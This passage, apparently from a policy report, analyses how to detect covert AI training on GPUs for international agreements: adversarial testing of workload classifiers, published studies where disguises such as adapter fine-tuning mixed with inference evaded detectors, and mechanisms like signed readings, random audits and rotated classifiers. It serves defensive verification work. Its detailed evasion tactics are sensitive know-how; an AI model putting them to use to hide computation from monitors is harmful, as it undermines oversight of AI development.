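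Detection should also fall as the team is allowed to give up more training speed. A disguised workload that spends less of its time on training is harder to distinguish from permitted work, so the detection rate should eventually drop to about the false-alarm rate. If it stays at 60% however much speed the team gives up, the team is probably using the extra allowance badly. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the allowed change to the input, and increasing that change until the attack succeeds every time. The equivalent plot for a workload classifier is detection rate against training speed lost.

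By the end of a test, more effort from the attacker should no longer lower the detection rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack and checking that it does not succeed more often. If the lowest detection rate fell from 70% to 43% in the last month of a test, it would probably have kept falling in a longer test, so the inspector should extend the test before using the 43% figure.

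A test is also weak if the attackers did not know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini say they had defined this kind of attacker only to show that some defences fail even against a very weak opponent. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Testing on workloads disguised before the detector existed is little better, and Kimpson lists the fact that the disguises were not adapted to the detector among the limits of his own results.

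Unexplained differences between similar attacks are worth investigating. One of the 13 defences in the 2020 study was a detector that rejected images it judged to be adversarial. Its designers tried two standard versions of an attack, which normally succeed about equally often, but one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other 32%. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to a non-standard step in the designers' attack code. They then built an attack that fooled the classifier on every image in one dataset without the detector rejecting any.

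If a detector relies on chance, for instance by taking readings at random times, the team should also make one attempt knowing those times. It then only has to train between readings, so if it still gets caught, it has probably made a mistake elsewhere.

### Why a random forest can look stronger than it is

The checks matter especially for random forests, because the usual attacks fail on them whether or not they are robust. A decision tree might test whether average power exceeds 400 watts. Raising the power from 380 to 381 watts changes nothing, while raising it from 399 to 401 may change the tree's vote. The forest's score therefore changes in steps and is flat between them. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient stays where it started.

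An evaluator who ran only a gradient-based attack on a forest would record a detection rate close to that for undisguised training. Athalye and colleagues found the same error in 2018, but in their cases the gradient had been hidden, whereas a forest never has a useful one. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) credits Kantchelian and colleagues with showing in 2016 that collections of trees are susceptible to evasion, just like neural networks. Some attacks need only scores or verdicts, some are prepared on a surrogate, and some search the trees directly. A test of a forest should include all three kinds, and the white-box team should use the actual trees.

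### What verification can prove about a forest

The step-like structure also helps the inspector. Every question in a tree divides the range of one feature in two, so the forest divides feature space (all possible combinations of feature values) into boxes, and the score is constant within each box. In principle, a program could check every box near a recorded training run and prove that none has a score below the threshold. This is called formal verification, and unlike a test, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Shi and colleagues say that worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so this kind of proof is out of reach for larger AI systems.

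The check is easy for a single tree because the running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*). A forest is much harder to check because an input ends at one endpoint, or leaf, in every tree, and the program has to consider combinations of leaves. With 400 trees of 100 leaves each, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ combinations, although most are contradictory, such as one that needs power to be both above 400 watts and below 300.

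Chen and colleagues treat each leaf as a point in a network and join two leaves from different trees if some input could reach both. A set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all joined to one another corresponds to a box. Their method searches for the set with the score most favourable to the attacker. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their method can stop early and still guarantee that no input within a certain distance of the recorded one evades the classifier. It was hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method.

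Model size is the main obstacle to verification. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and finds that the time grows exponentially with model size. Random forests seemed harder to verify than boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Rahman and Tajdari's forest has 400 trees of unlimited depth, so it is probably hard to verify. An inspector who wanted proofs might prefer their boosted classifier, which was almost as accurate on ordinary work.

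Approximate verification is faster and can prove that no evasion exists, but according to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), it may also report an evasion for an input that is secure. Another approach is to train only forests that are easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara and Prezza, 2023) did this with a restricted type of forest that ordinary hardware could verify in seconds. These forests resisted evasion better than ordinary ones but were somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. For an inspector, even a small loss of accuracy could mean many more false alarms.

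Verification works on feature values, which a host cannot set directly. The 166 features in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier all come from the same nine readings, so many combinations of values are impossible. For example, average power cannot exceed maximum power. Other combinations are arithmetically possible, but no chip could produce them while training at a useful speed, because training uses extra energy. If a verifier finds an evading point, the test team must still check whether any real workload could produce it. A proof that a region contains no evading points covers every combination in the region, possible or not, so it holds for every workload whose features fall there.

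The inspector can tighten the result by telling the verifier which combinations to ignore. This is safe for rules of arithmetic, such as that average power cannot exceed maximum power, but riskier for beliefs about what training must look like. If the inspector wrongly rules out something that a host could build, the proof will not cover it.

A more serious limitation is that most of these proofs cover only small changes to particular recorded inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a proof does not apply to other examples. Considering only small changes makes sense for images, because an attacker wants the picture to look the same to a person. A host has no such reason to stay close to an ordinary training run, and can change every feature by a large amount as long as the model still learns. A proof that no point within 5% of a recorded run evades the detector would not cover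 strategy C, which cuts training speed by 60%.

To cover disguises of that kind, the inspector would have to define the region of feature space that contains all useful training, however disguised, and verify the classifier across all of it. The definition would have to specify how much training counts as useful and what limits that puts on each of the 166 features. An inspector who could write it accurately would already know most of what the classifier is supposed to learn. Until an inspector can do that, verification can show how much random noise or minor adjustment a detector tolerates, but only a capable test team can show how well it works against a determined host.

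## How far the published tests of GPU workload classifiers meet that standard

Four published studies measure how well a detector recognises disguised AI training. In two of them the attacker had full knowledge of a detector, but one attacker studied a version that the researchers then replaced, and the other tried only a narrow range of disguises. Inspectors most need the result of a long, informed search for ways to beat the detector they would install, and none of the studies provides it.

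### Five rounds of attack and repair

MIRI released the largest of these studies in June 2026, and Rahman and Tajdari presented it at a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement would depend on a classifier of this kind.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded the nine NVML readings in 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs. They used nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to NVIDIA's B200 for data centres.

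The headline accuracy of 98.2% is the share of 30-second windows correctly labelled as training or not training. The classifier caught 98.9% of the training windows and flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari do not test a rule for turning flags into alarms.

The paper presents 98.2% as its result on undisguised work, but that figure rests on 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so it must include many disguised ones. A stricter figure is 97.6%, the classifier's average accuracy when tested on an undisguised workload left out of its training examples.

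In each of the main experiment's five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how much of the disguised training it caught, and then retrained it on the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. They used the held-out strategy test on each family in turn to estimate how a retrained classifier would handle a new kind of disguise.

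| Round | General kind of disguise | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations of earlier methods, on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
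| 5 | Any, with full sight of the round-four classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier caught all the disguised work whenever its training examples included every family, but this shows only that it can recognise families it was trained on.

On the held-out test, the 18 families from the first four rounds have an average detection rate of 95.2%. Adding the two white-box families from round five lowers the average to 92.2%. A host that knew the results would pick from the five families below 90%. The worst of the 18, which keeps the chip lightly loaded, is detected 59% of the time.

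The two white-box families both refine a finished model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, and the classifier detected it 87.4% of the time on average across eight variants. Adapter fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The classifier detected it 42.6% of the time on average across three variants. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the low rate to the small size of the change, which leaves little trace when the chip is also doing a lot of inference.

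### Nobody attacked the final classifier

The round-five figures come from several classifiers. The attacker studied the round-four classifier, which caught only 6% of the training under the best disguise. The 42.6% and 87.4% come from two later classifiers, each trained on everything except the family used to test it. An inspector would install another version, trained on all 20 families. The only results for that version are on disguises it was trained on.

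The 43–87% figure measures how well disguises designed against an old classifier work on a new one that the attacker has never examined, so it is not a white-box result for the final detector. The new classifier also had an advantage, because when Rahman and Tajdari held out adapter fine-tuning, the training examples still included the other white-box family and several earlier ways of mixing training with inference. The study's only white-box result, 6–100%, is for a classifier that they have since replaced.

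The 43% figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the final classifier's performance. The classifier would do better on these particular disguises, because it was trained on them, but it might do much worse against a host that had studied it.

The earlier rounds give some idea of what a sixth might show. The detection rate for the hardest new disguise, measured before each retraining, rose from 6% in round one to 20%, 48% and then 71% in round four, so the classifier seemed to be getting harder to fool. The rate fell back to 6% when the attacker looked inside the classifier. The families differ so much between rounds that this sequence is only suggestive, but it fits the experience with image classifiers and chatbots.

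The white-box attack was also small, producing 11 variants in two families. Rahman and Tajdari do not report how long they searched or how many attempts they discarded. A host with a replica could try far more variants.

They also give one false-alarm rate for the whole collection rather than one for each retrained classifier, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement in detection came from flagging more workloads of every kind.

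### The case that defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", partly because training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text, and a host cannot avoid the extra energy use without giving up the weight updates. They expect energy to become more important for classification as attackers learn to manipulate other signals.

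The physics is sound, but the comparison assumes a fixed amount of text, and the inspector does not know how much text a chip has processed. A host can train slowly enough that its chip draws no more power than one doing inference. The argument establishes that hiding training puts the host at some disadvantage, but not how large that disadvantage is.

An energy total also limits computation less tightly than it appears to. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computation an operator could run before using more energy than the declared work could honestly have needed. The answer depends on the energy per arithmetic operation, which varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, and they can't be read from a power meter.

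For NVIDIA's A100 chip, the calculated upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 times everything the chip could compute in the declared format during the period. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value that best suits a cheater. Real schedules may not be able to reach it, but one adversarial schedule hid at least 0.41 on the same scale. The limit fell to 0.059 when the inspector had the strongest set of extra checks, including re-running the declared work under known conditions. These figures concern total energy only. A classifier that also reads patterns over time can do better, but it cannot rely on energy alone to stop a host that manipulates everything else.

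Rahman and Tajdari's strongest evidence is that their retrained classifier almost always caught training spread over several chips. But all four multi-chip families come from round four, not the white-box round, so nobody knows whether an attacker who could see inside the classifier would have been caught as often.

They also argue that a classifier that has learned a few white-box disguises becomes much harder to fool with others. The rise from 6% to 43% at the bottom of the range supports this, but it is based on only two families.

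They call for more white-box rounds to find out whether resistance improves in general or an attacker with full knowledge can always win, and how much performance the attacker would lose. All their disguises used PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit for AI, and they note that an attacker who wrote custom code for the chip might be able to do more.

### A power probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp used their electrical current probe on one NVIDIA H200 to make 930 genuine recordings of 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%.

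They then applied four kinds of disguise to all 17 models, which gave 680 more recordings. Unlike Rahman and Tajdari, they also measured how much each disguise reduced the amount of training text processed per second, compared with full fine-tuning of the same model. The detection figures in the table are 95% intervals for the average over the 17 models, so individual models can fall outside them. The speed figures are the smallest and largest reductions among four models.

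| General kind of disguise | Caught, trained on genuine work only | Caught, trained on the other three disguises too | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing adapter fine-tuning with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

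Two studies with different sensors therefore found the same weak point. Adapter fine-tuning starts from a finished model and can change only a small part of it, so a host could not ordinarily use it to build a new frontier model from scratch. This weakness could therefore matter less under an agreement that caps only large new training runs than under one that also limits improvements to existing models.

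Gargiulo and Kulp responded to the weak result by adding a rule that checks for the short dip in power that the optimizer update leaves, even when inference fills the rest of the recording. Detection of the hardest disguise rose to 98–100%. This result deserves to be taken seriously because they set the rule's threshold using genuine recordings only, and a typical disguised recording cleared it easily, scoring about 0.68 against thresholds between 0.32 and 0.47. However, the rule added false alarms when they set the threshold on some of the genuine recordings and checked it on the rest.

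More importantly, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing which disguise beat their classifier, and nobody who knew about the rule has since tried to evade it. The disguises were also not optimised against any version of the detector. The 98% score therefore comes from testing a new defence against an attack that predates it, which Tramèr and colleagues would regard as a sanity check. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their attacks are not a comprehensive test.

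They suggest that the probe's much faster sampling makes evasion substantially harder, and compare their results with the 42.6% from Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. The comparison favours the probe because Rahman and Tajdari's attacker had studied a classifier and the attacker in the probe's tests had not. They also give the earlier study's average on held-out strategies as 98.2%, but that is its accuracy on the whole collection. The held-out average is 95.2%, or 92.2% with the white-box families.

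Kimpson independently tested two published versions of the classifier on his own recordings from the same model of chip. The version retrained on disguised work caught a hidden training run that the version trained only on genuine work missed entirely, but it also flagged all the permitted prompt-reading, compared with 2.4% for the other version. The published accuracy did not reveal either the missed run or the false alarms.

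### Two newer tests

Kimpson published results for his own method in November 2026. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows of hidden training across five kinds of disguise that he had not used to build it. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

These are the best figures in the literature, but the disguises were the easiest to detect. Kimpson did not adapt them to his detector, and they did not include the mixture of adapter fine-tuning and inference that was the most effective disguise in the other two studies. He measured the window results on recordings he already had while developing the method, and held back a separate day's recordings only to test the monitor and measure false alarms.

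The margin was also thin. On a scale where a higher score means less resemblance to the declared work, permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and hidden training scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A host that could lower its score by a few hundredths might avoid detection. Only an adaptive attack could show how hard that would be.

A month earlier, Kimpson and colleagues had tested, in simulation, a detector that reads a whole facility's power. Their threat model is close to white-box. The operator knows the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the meter's specification, so the only unknown is the random noise in the readings.

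The tests covered eight ways of disguising the schedule of a training run, at 46 settings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. The main exception was extreme variation in the amount of work from one training step to the next, which hid 55% of the windows in one version and 73% in another.

Evidence from successive windows adds up over a long run, so Kimpson and colleagues also simulated 200 day-long runs with each version. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run, the detector caught every run with the earlier version within six hours. With the later version, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. In 25 of the 200 runs with the later version, the evidence did not build up at all, and the test would not have raised an alarm however long it continued. A host that rehearsed against a copy of the detector could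 choose to run one of those 25, and its chance of exposure by this test would then be close to the false-alarm rate.

The attacker had the required knowledge but made little use of it. Kimpson and colleagues tried a fixed list of disguises one at a time, never combined them, and describe their search as limited. They developed only one idea further, and its second version hid more with less overhead, so a longer search would probably have found something better still. The detector could also be improved, since a more elaborate calculation raised detection from 45% to 61% of windows for the first version of that disguise and from 28% to 36% for the second.

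Because the power data are simulated, all these rates depend on how closely the simulation matches a real data centre. The training part draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

### What hiding costs a state

Rahman and Tajdari say that even if the hardware protects the readings, the host can still dilute its training or pad it with idle time. They call the economics of doing so "unviable at frontier scale" but leave measuring the loss of speed to future work.

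*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes the opposite view. It calls many ways of distinguishing training from inference by power or chip activity "easily spoofable" by a state, for example by making training 20% slower, and judges that a state could accept that slowdown. The 20% figure was an illustration from 2024, before anyone had published a test of this kind. All the overheads that Gargiulo and Kulp measured are higher, and the most effective disguise also had the highest overhead on three of their four models.

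Whether a state could afford the measured slowdowns depends on the size of the training run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a disguise that cuts training speed by 69% would raise the number of H100 chips needed to finish in 90 days from about 600 to about 1,950. At the price Scher and colleagues give for a 16-chip cluster, the extra chips would cost about $42 million, which few governments with an AI programme would find too expensive. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra 135,000 or so chips would cost over $4 billion. A large state could still pay that if it thought the model was important enough, but it would find it hard to buy so many chips quietly.

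The state might not have to buy more chips. It could use chips it had already declared for inference and serve its own users less, or it could accept a later finishing date. In either case, the drawback that matters to a government is delay or lost service, so the claim that evasion is uneconomic applies better to a company that rents chips by the hour than to a state that owns them.

Training speed may also be the wrong measure of how much a disguise hinders training. The disguises that worked best against the simulated power meter involve no waiting, so the chip processes as much text per hour as it would in undisguised training, and Gargiulo and Kulp's measure would show almost no loss of speed. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with and without these disguises and compared how well it had learned. Training with the disguise that hid 73% of windows took 93% more computation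 to reach the same quality, or 81% more after they had tuned both the disguised and undisguised training. Training with the one that hid 55% took 267% more.

For the 600-chip run, an 81% penalty would mean about 490 extra chips, or roughly $15 million. The model in this experiment had only 30 million weights, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the penalty would be similar at frontier scale. Their result also suggests that Gargiulo and Kulp's 28–69% understates the penalty for any disguise that makes each piece of training less effective. Adapter fine-tuning is probably one such disguise, because it restricts what the model can learn.

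### Knowledge, version and scale side by side

None of the four studies tested real training on more than eight chips. A 90-day run at the MIRI draft's upper limit would use about 75 times as many. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility and used a single real chip to measure costs. Kimpson also notes that he did not test one probe on several chips at once, which an inspector might want to do to save on equipment.

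The table gives each study's lowest detection rate against the best disguise, and what the attacker knew about the exact version of the classifier that produced that rate.

| Study | Knowledge given to the attacker | Version attacked | Worst result | Cost of the disguise | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, before the last retraining | Everything about this version | Round-four classifier, since replaced | 6% caught | Not measured | Eight chips at most |
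| Rahman and Tajdari, after it | Only the round-four classifier | Retrained classifier that had not seen the disguise | 42.6% caught | Not measured | Eight chips at most |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, without the added rule | None used | Classifier trained on the other three disguises | 48–88% caught | 34–69% of training speed | One chip |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, with the added rule | None used; the rule came later | The same classifier plus the rule | 98–100% caught | 34–69% of training speed | One chip |
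| Kimpson and colleagues | Everything except the noise in the readings | Final detector, with a limited search | 27% of five-minute windows caught; 87% of runs within a day | 81–93% more computation | Simulated facility |
| Kimpson | None used | Final detector | At least 99.9% of windows caught | Not measured | One chip |

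## Deciding which parts of the detector can stay secret

In the published tests, disguises worked best when the attacker had studied the classifier, so an inspector has a reason to hide it. Cipher designers faced the same choice in the nineteenth century. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers, including that the keys should be easy to change and that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened the rule about theft to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a security system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

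Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an inspector may keep the classifier private but has to work out how well it would perform if the host knew everything except the key.

### What counts as a key

A cipher's key is a random number, so knowing the rest of the system does not help anyone guess it, and replacing it is easy. But a host that knows the training recipe for a workload classifier can train a close copy without seeing the original's parameters, and replacing those parameters requires new training and a new adaptive test.

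| Part of the detector | Can it stay secret from the host? | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, firmware and most features | No, the host owns them, vets them or can read about them | New equipment and new vetting |
| Parameters and threshold | For a time, if the inspector does the analysis elsewhere | Retraining and a new adaptive test |
| Private signing key | As long as the device resists tampering | A new key and perhaps a new device |
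| Sampling times, audit choices and random test numbers | Until the inspector uses them | Another random draw |

The entries in the last row are most like keys. The mechanisms described below differ in how much they depend on those entries and in what they still achieve when the host knows everything in the rows above.

### Signed readings

During the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, faced the problem of trusting a sensor on a rival's soil when it worked on seismic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests from inside another country. The inspector wanted to be sure that the data came unaltered from its own instrument, while the host wanted to be sure that the station was sending only seismic data. Encryption would have satisfied the inspector, but the host could not have read what was leaving its territory.

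Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, described a solution in his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. A device sends each reading in readable form with a digital signature, which it computes from the reading and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if any digit of the reading has been changed.

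With only one signature, the host might fear that the inspector, who made the key, could invent an incriminating record and sign it. Simmons therefore linked several authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. The parties can then forge a record undetected only if all of them collude, and an outside arbiter can check the data too. None of the data has to be secret. A later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for agreements with many members, and their use at every critical monitoring station.

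Simmons's scheme satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because the host can know the whole design and still cannot sign for the others. But Simmons assumed that a suitable sensor already existed and that the host could cheat only by manipulating its data. A signature proves which device produced a reading and that nobody has changed it, but not that the host ran the workload honestly.

A state with years of access to a device in its own building may be able to extract the key inside it, and Cankaya doubts that full protection against such tampering will exist soon.

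### Secret sampling times

An inspector that examines only some of the host's work can publish its whole method and keep only the inspection times secret. The US Environmental Protection Agency did something similar after the Volkswagen case, when it kept emissions limits public but made its tests harder to recognise.

The rule for randomly choosing inspection times matters because the host will know it. Suppose the inspector waits between 0 and 120 days after each visit, with every length of wait equally likely. Right after a visit, the host has a 92% chance of ten days without another. If 100 days have passed without a visit, the chance is only 50%. The host would therefore do its riskiest work just after the inspectors leave.

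The inspector can remove this pattern by drawing separately each day, with a fixed 1 in 60 chance of a visit. The average wait is about the same, but the chance of no visit in the next ten days is always 85%, regardless of when the last visit was. The inspector loses only the guarantee of a visit within 120 days. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes checks at intervals drawn by the earlier method, over seconds instead of days, and reports no practical advantage in the alternatives. Its checks look for data that should always be in a chip's memory, so the host has less to gain from a period without checks.

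The times of readings also have to stay secret while the work is running, or the host can pause the forbidden work as a reading begins. A schedule drawn up in advance is stored on a computer or in the device itself, where the host may find a way to read it.

### Commit first, choose later

Cankaya's design has no schedule to steal, and neither does *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford proposal he wrote with four colleagues. The host first commits to a record of everything, and the inspector chooses what to examine only afterwards.

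In Cankaya's version, a tap on the data centre's link copies the traffic and calculates a hash of each group of packets. In practice, nobody can construct different data with the same hash. Only the hashes leave the building, and both sides note when each one arrives. The tap does not add its own timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. The host keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else.

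Weeks or years later, the inspector names some of the hashes. The host must put the matching data into a secure room on its own site, where each side has a computer that it trusts. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the host fails outright. If they match, the computers repeat the declared calculation and compare the result with what the host's chips sent out. For the heavy arithmetic, the inspector may need a powerful chip that it does not trust. In that case, its own small computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the host's claimed output, so that a compromised chip cannot copy the expected answer.

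The host can know all of this in advance. Even infiltrating the inspectorate would not reveal which records will be checked, because nobody draws the sample until the work has run. But the host also needs assurance that the inspector is not picking records for their commercial or military value. The Oxford proposal uses a coin-flip protocol to fill in random fields in network packets, and the same protocol would also work for drawing the sample. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result.

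### How much a 1% audit catches

Suppose the host does forbidden training in 300 windows, and each window has a 1% chance of being audited. The chance that the inspector audits none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of auditing at least one.

This calculation assumes that the audit recognises every violation it examines. The table shows the results when it misses some. The 6% and 43% rows use the worst detection rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured against the white-box disguises before and after retraining, respectively.

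| Chance that the audit recognises a violation | Cheating caught, if each window is an independent trial | Cheating caught, if a disguise always fails or always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | 86% |
| 43% | 73% | 41% |
| 6% | 16% | 6% |

The right-hand column is probably more accurate, because a disguise that gets past a trained classifier in one window will probably get past it in the others too.

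Cankaya's audit avoids this problem because it repeats the calculation instead of looking for patterns in a signal, so the host has no classifier to fool at that stage. If an inspector used the same procedure to supply power readings to a workload classifier, the classifier would still have its weaknesses. The host could disguise its training and hand over accurate power records that matched their hashes.

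The same formula gives the number of checks an inspector needs. Cankaya calculates that if 1% of a site's work breaks the rules, 300 random checks will find a violation 95.1% of the time, however large the site is. If a host hid a 600-chip run among 100,000 chips, it would be misusing 0.6% of them, and the inspector would need about 500 checks for the same 95% chance. The host is less likely to be caught if it can make forbidden work a smaller share of the total. At a violation rate of 0.1%, 300 checks find a violation only 26% of the time.

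Sampling cannot fix the main gap in recording traffic at the edge of the building, which is that hidden work can still happen inside. The Oxford proposal makes it harder to get the results of that work out of the data centre, but does not directly prevent the work. Even this holds only if every route out passes through the device, which depends on physical monitoring of the site. Copying the heavier traffic between chips would record more of the training itself, but Cankaya expects this to be much more demanding and possibly to require random sampling.

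### Randomised and rotated classifiers

An inspector could also keep several classifiers and choose between them in secret. Suppose classifier A flags disguise X 90% of the time and disguise Y only 10% of the time, and classifier B does the opposite. If the host knows that A is in use, it will use Y and be flagged 10% of the time. If the inspector tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, each disguise is flagged 50% of the time.

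A host that has copies of both classifiers can look for a disguise that works fairly well against each. If A and B both flag disguise Z 30% of the time, Z works less well than Y against A alone but better than either X or Y when a coin toss picks the classifier. The host doesn't need to predict the draw, because it chooses the disguise with the lowest detection rate averaged over all the classifiers the inspector might use.

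Extra classifiers add little to the work of private testing. Most of that work is running the disguised workload on a chip and recording the readings. Once the host has a recording, scoring it with 20 classifiers takes almost as little effort as scoring it with one. In their 2018 re-test of image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues beat randomised defences by optimising the average result over many random draws.

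Randomising between classifiers helps more if they have different weaknesses, which is hard to arrange when they are trained on the same recordings. Rahman and Tajdari's random forest and boosted trees nearly always agree on ordinary workloads, and nobody has measured how often a disguise that evades one also evades the other.

The host's chance of evading detection also depends on how often the inspector draws a classifier at random. Suppose there are 20 classifiers, and 19 always miss a certain disguise while one always catches it. If the inspector draws once for a whole 90-day run, the host has a 95% chance of success. If the inspector draws again every day, that chance falls to 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. Frequent draws are therefore very effective against a disguise that even one classifier catches, but useless against a disguise that beats all 20.

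The inspector could instead run all 20 every day and flag any window that at least one of them flags. If each has a false-alarm rate of 2% and their errors are independent, this would flag about a third of all permitted windows, compared with 2% when the inspector runs only one, drawn in secret.

Rotation means replacing the classifier with a newly trained one every few months. The nearest evidence for it is the rise from 6% to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's last round, which depended on the attacker not having the new version. If the host knows the training method, it can train dozens of possible successors itself and look for a disguise that beats most of them. If the agreement also lets the host review each update before it takes effect, the host does not need to guess what the next version will be.

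### Test computations the host cannot prepare

An inspector can also send work to the chips and time the answers, which arrive late if another large job is using a chip's arithmetic units or memory. Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of computation for this purpose in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

One method starts by filling part of a chip's memory with random data. At an unpredictable time, the inspector sends new random numbers. The chip must combine them with the stored data in a long series of hashes and return a short result. The method can be entirely public because the host cannot calculate the result before it receives the numbers.

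On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of random data in its memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the host had moved the data to the computer's main memory. Running a language model that needed about 48 gigabytes on the same chip also caused a visible delay, because the model and the data together exceeded the chip's 96 gigabytes. In another test, a matrix multiplication puzzle averaged 2.3 seconds on an otherwise idle H100 and 4.7 seconds while a large model was running.

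These delays show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not whether the other work is training. To use them, an inspector would need to know how much capacity the permitted work should take and then test whether the rest is free. Of the four tests that occupy spare capacity, three ran continuously and slowed the permitted work. The memory test hardly slowed it, but took up a large share of the memory.

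A state could also pass these tests by having a spare chip answer while the monitored one trains. The method can distinguish between chip models, but not between two chips of the same model. Monfared and colleagues accept this as outside their threat model, but it is a serious gap when the host has thousands of identical chips. Cankaya suggests closing it by timing responses so precisely that the inspector could distinguish one server's memory from another's. He knows of no demonstration of this over a network, and thinks some versions would need a probe beside every server.

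Monfared and colleagues make "no claim of full adversarial resistance". They did not measure error rates or set a threshold for calling a delay suspicious, and they leave open how an attacker would adapt. Their results are best read as evidence that the signals exist.

### Keeping traces for later analysis

A host can test evasion methods only against classifiers that already exist. Cankaya argues that if an inspector can re-examine old records with newer software, much as the IOC retested doping samples from the London Olympics, an attacker has to guess which patterns that software will detect.

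Storage isn't an obstacle for slow sensors. Nine readings a second from each of 600 chips, at four bytes each, come to about 170 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits on a laptop. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe takes ten million samples a second. At two bytes a sample, recording the same 600 chips for 90 days would fill about 93,000 terabytes. At their reduced rate of 38,000 samples a second, it would take about 350 terabytes, or fewer than 20 large hard disks. An inspector would have to decide at the start how much detail to keep, because later classifiers can't use detail that wasn't recorded.

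The host can store the records itself if the inspector keeps the hashes. If the host deletes anything, it will fail a later challenge, although it could blame a disk failure. An agreement would therefore need rules on backup copies and on how many losses the inspector will tolerate.

Future classifiers are secret from the host only because they do not exist yet. The host can build better classifiers of its own, and if its laboratory is ahead of the inspector's, it can test disguises against something close to the next version. It can also make a disguise stronger than current classifiers require. But the disguise has to survive every method that anyone invents while the records last, and the host can't test whether it will.

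Repeated analysis also raises the risk of falsely accusing an honest host. Suppose each new classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest site when the inspector runs it over the stored records. If the inspector ran a new version every three months for ten years and the errors were independent, the site would have a 33% chance of at least one false accusation. The real figure would be lower because successive versions would share many of their errors, but an honest host would probably still want a limit on rescoring or a rule that a new result only opens an inquiry.

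### What the host cannot vet

The host cannot check anything the inspector hides from it. The host's reasons for insisting on mutual vetting therefore conflict with the inspector's reasons for keeping the classifier secret. How serious the conflict is depends on what the inspector wants to hide.

Random numbers can stay secret with little trouble. The host can check that the program using a number is harmless for every possible value, then let the inspector keep the value secret until it is needed. However, a sequence of supposedly random choices can carry a hidden message, and Simmons discovered that even a valid signature can contain one. The Oxford coin-flip protocol reduces this risk by letting neither side choose the numbers alone.

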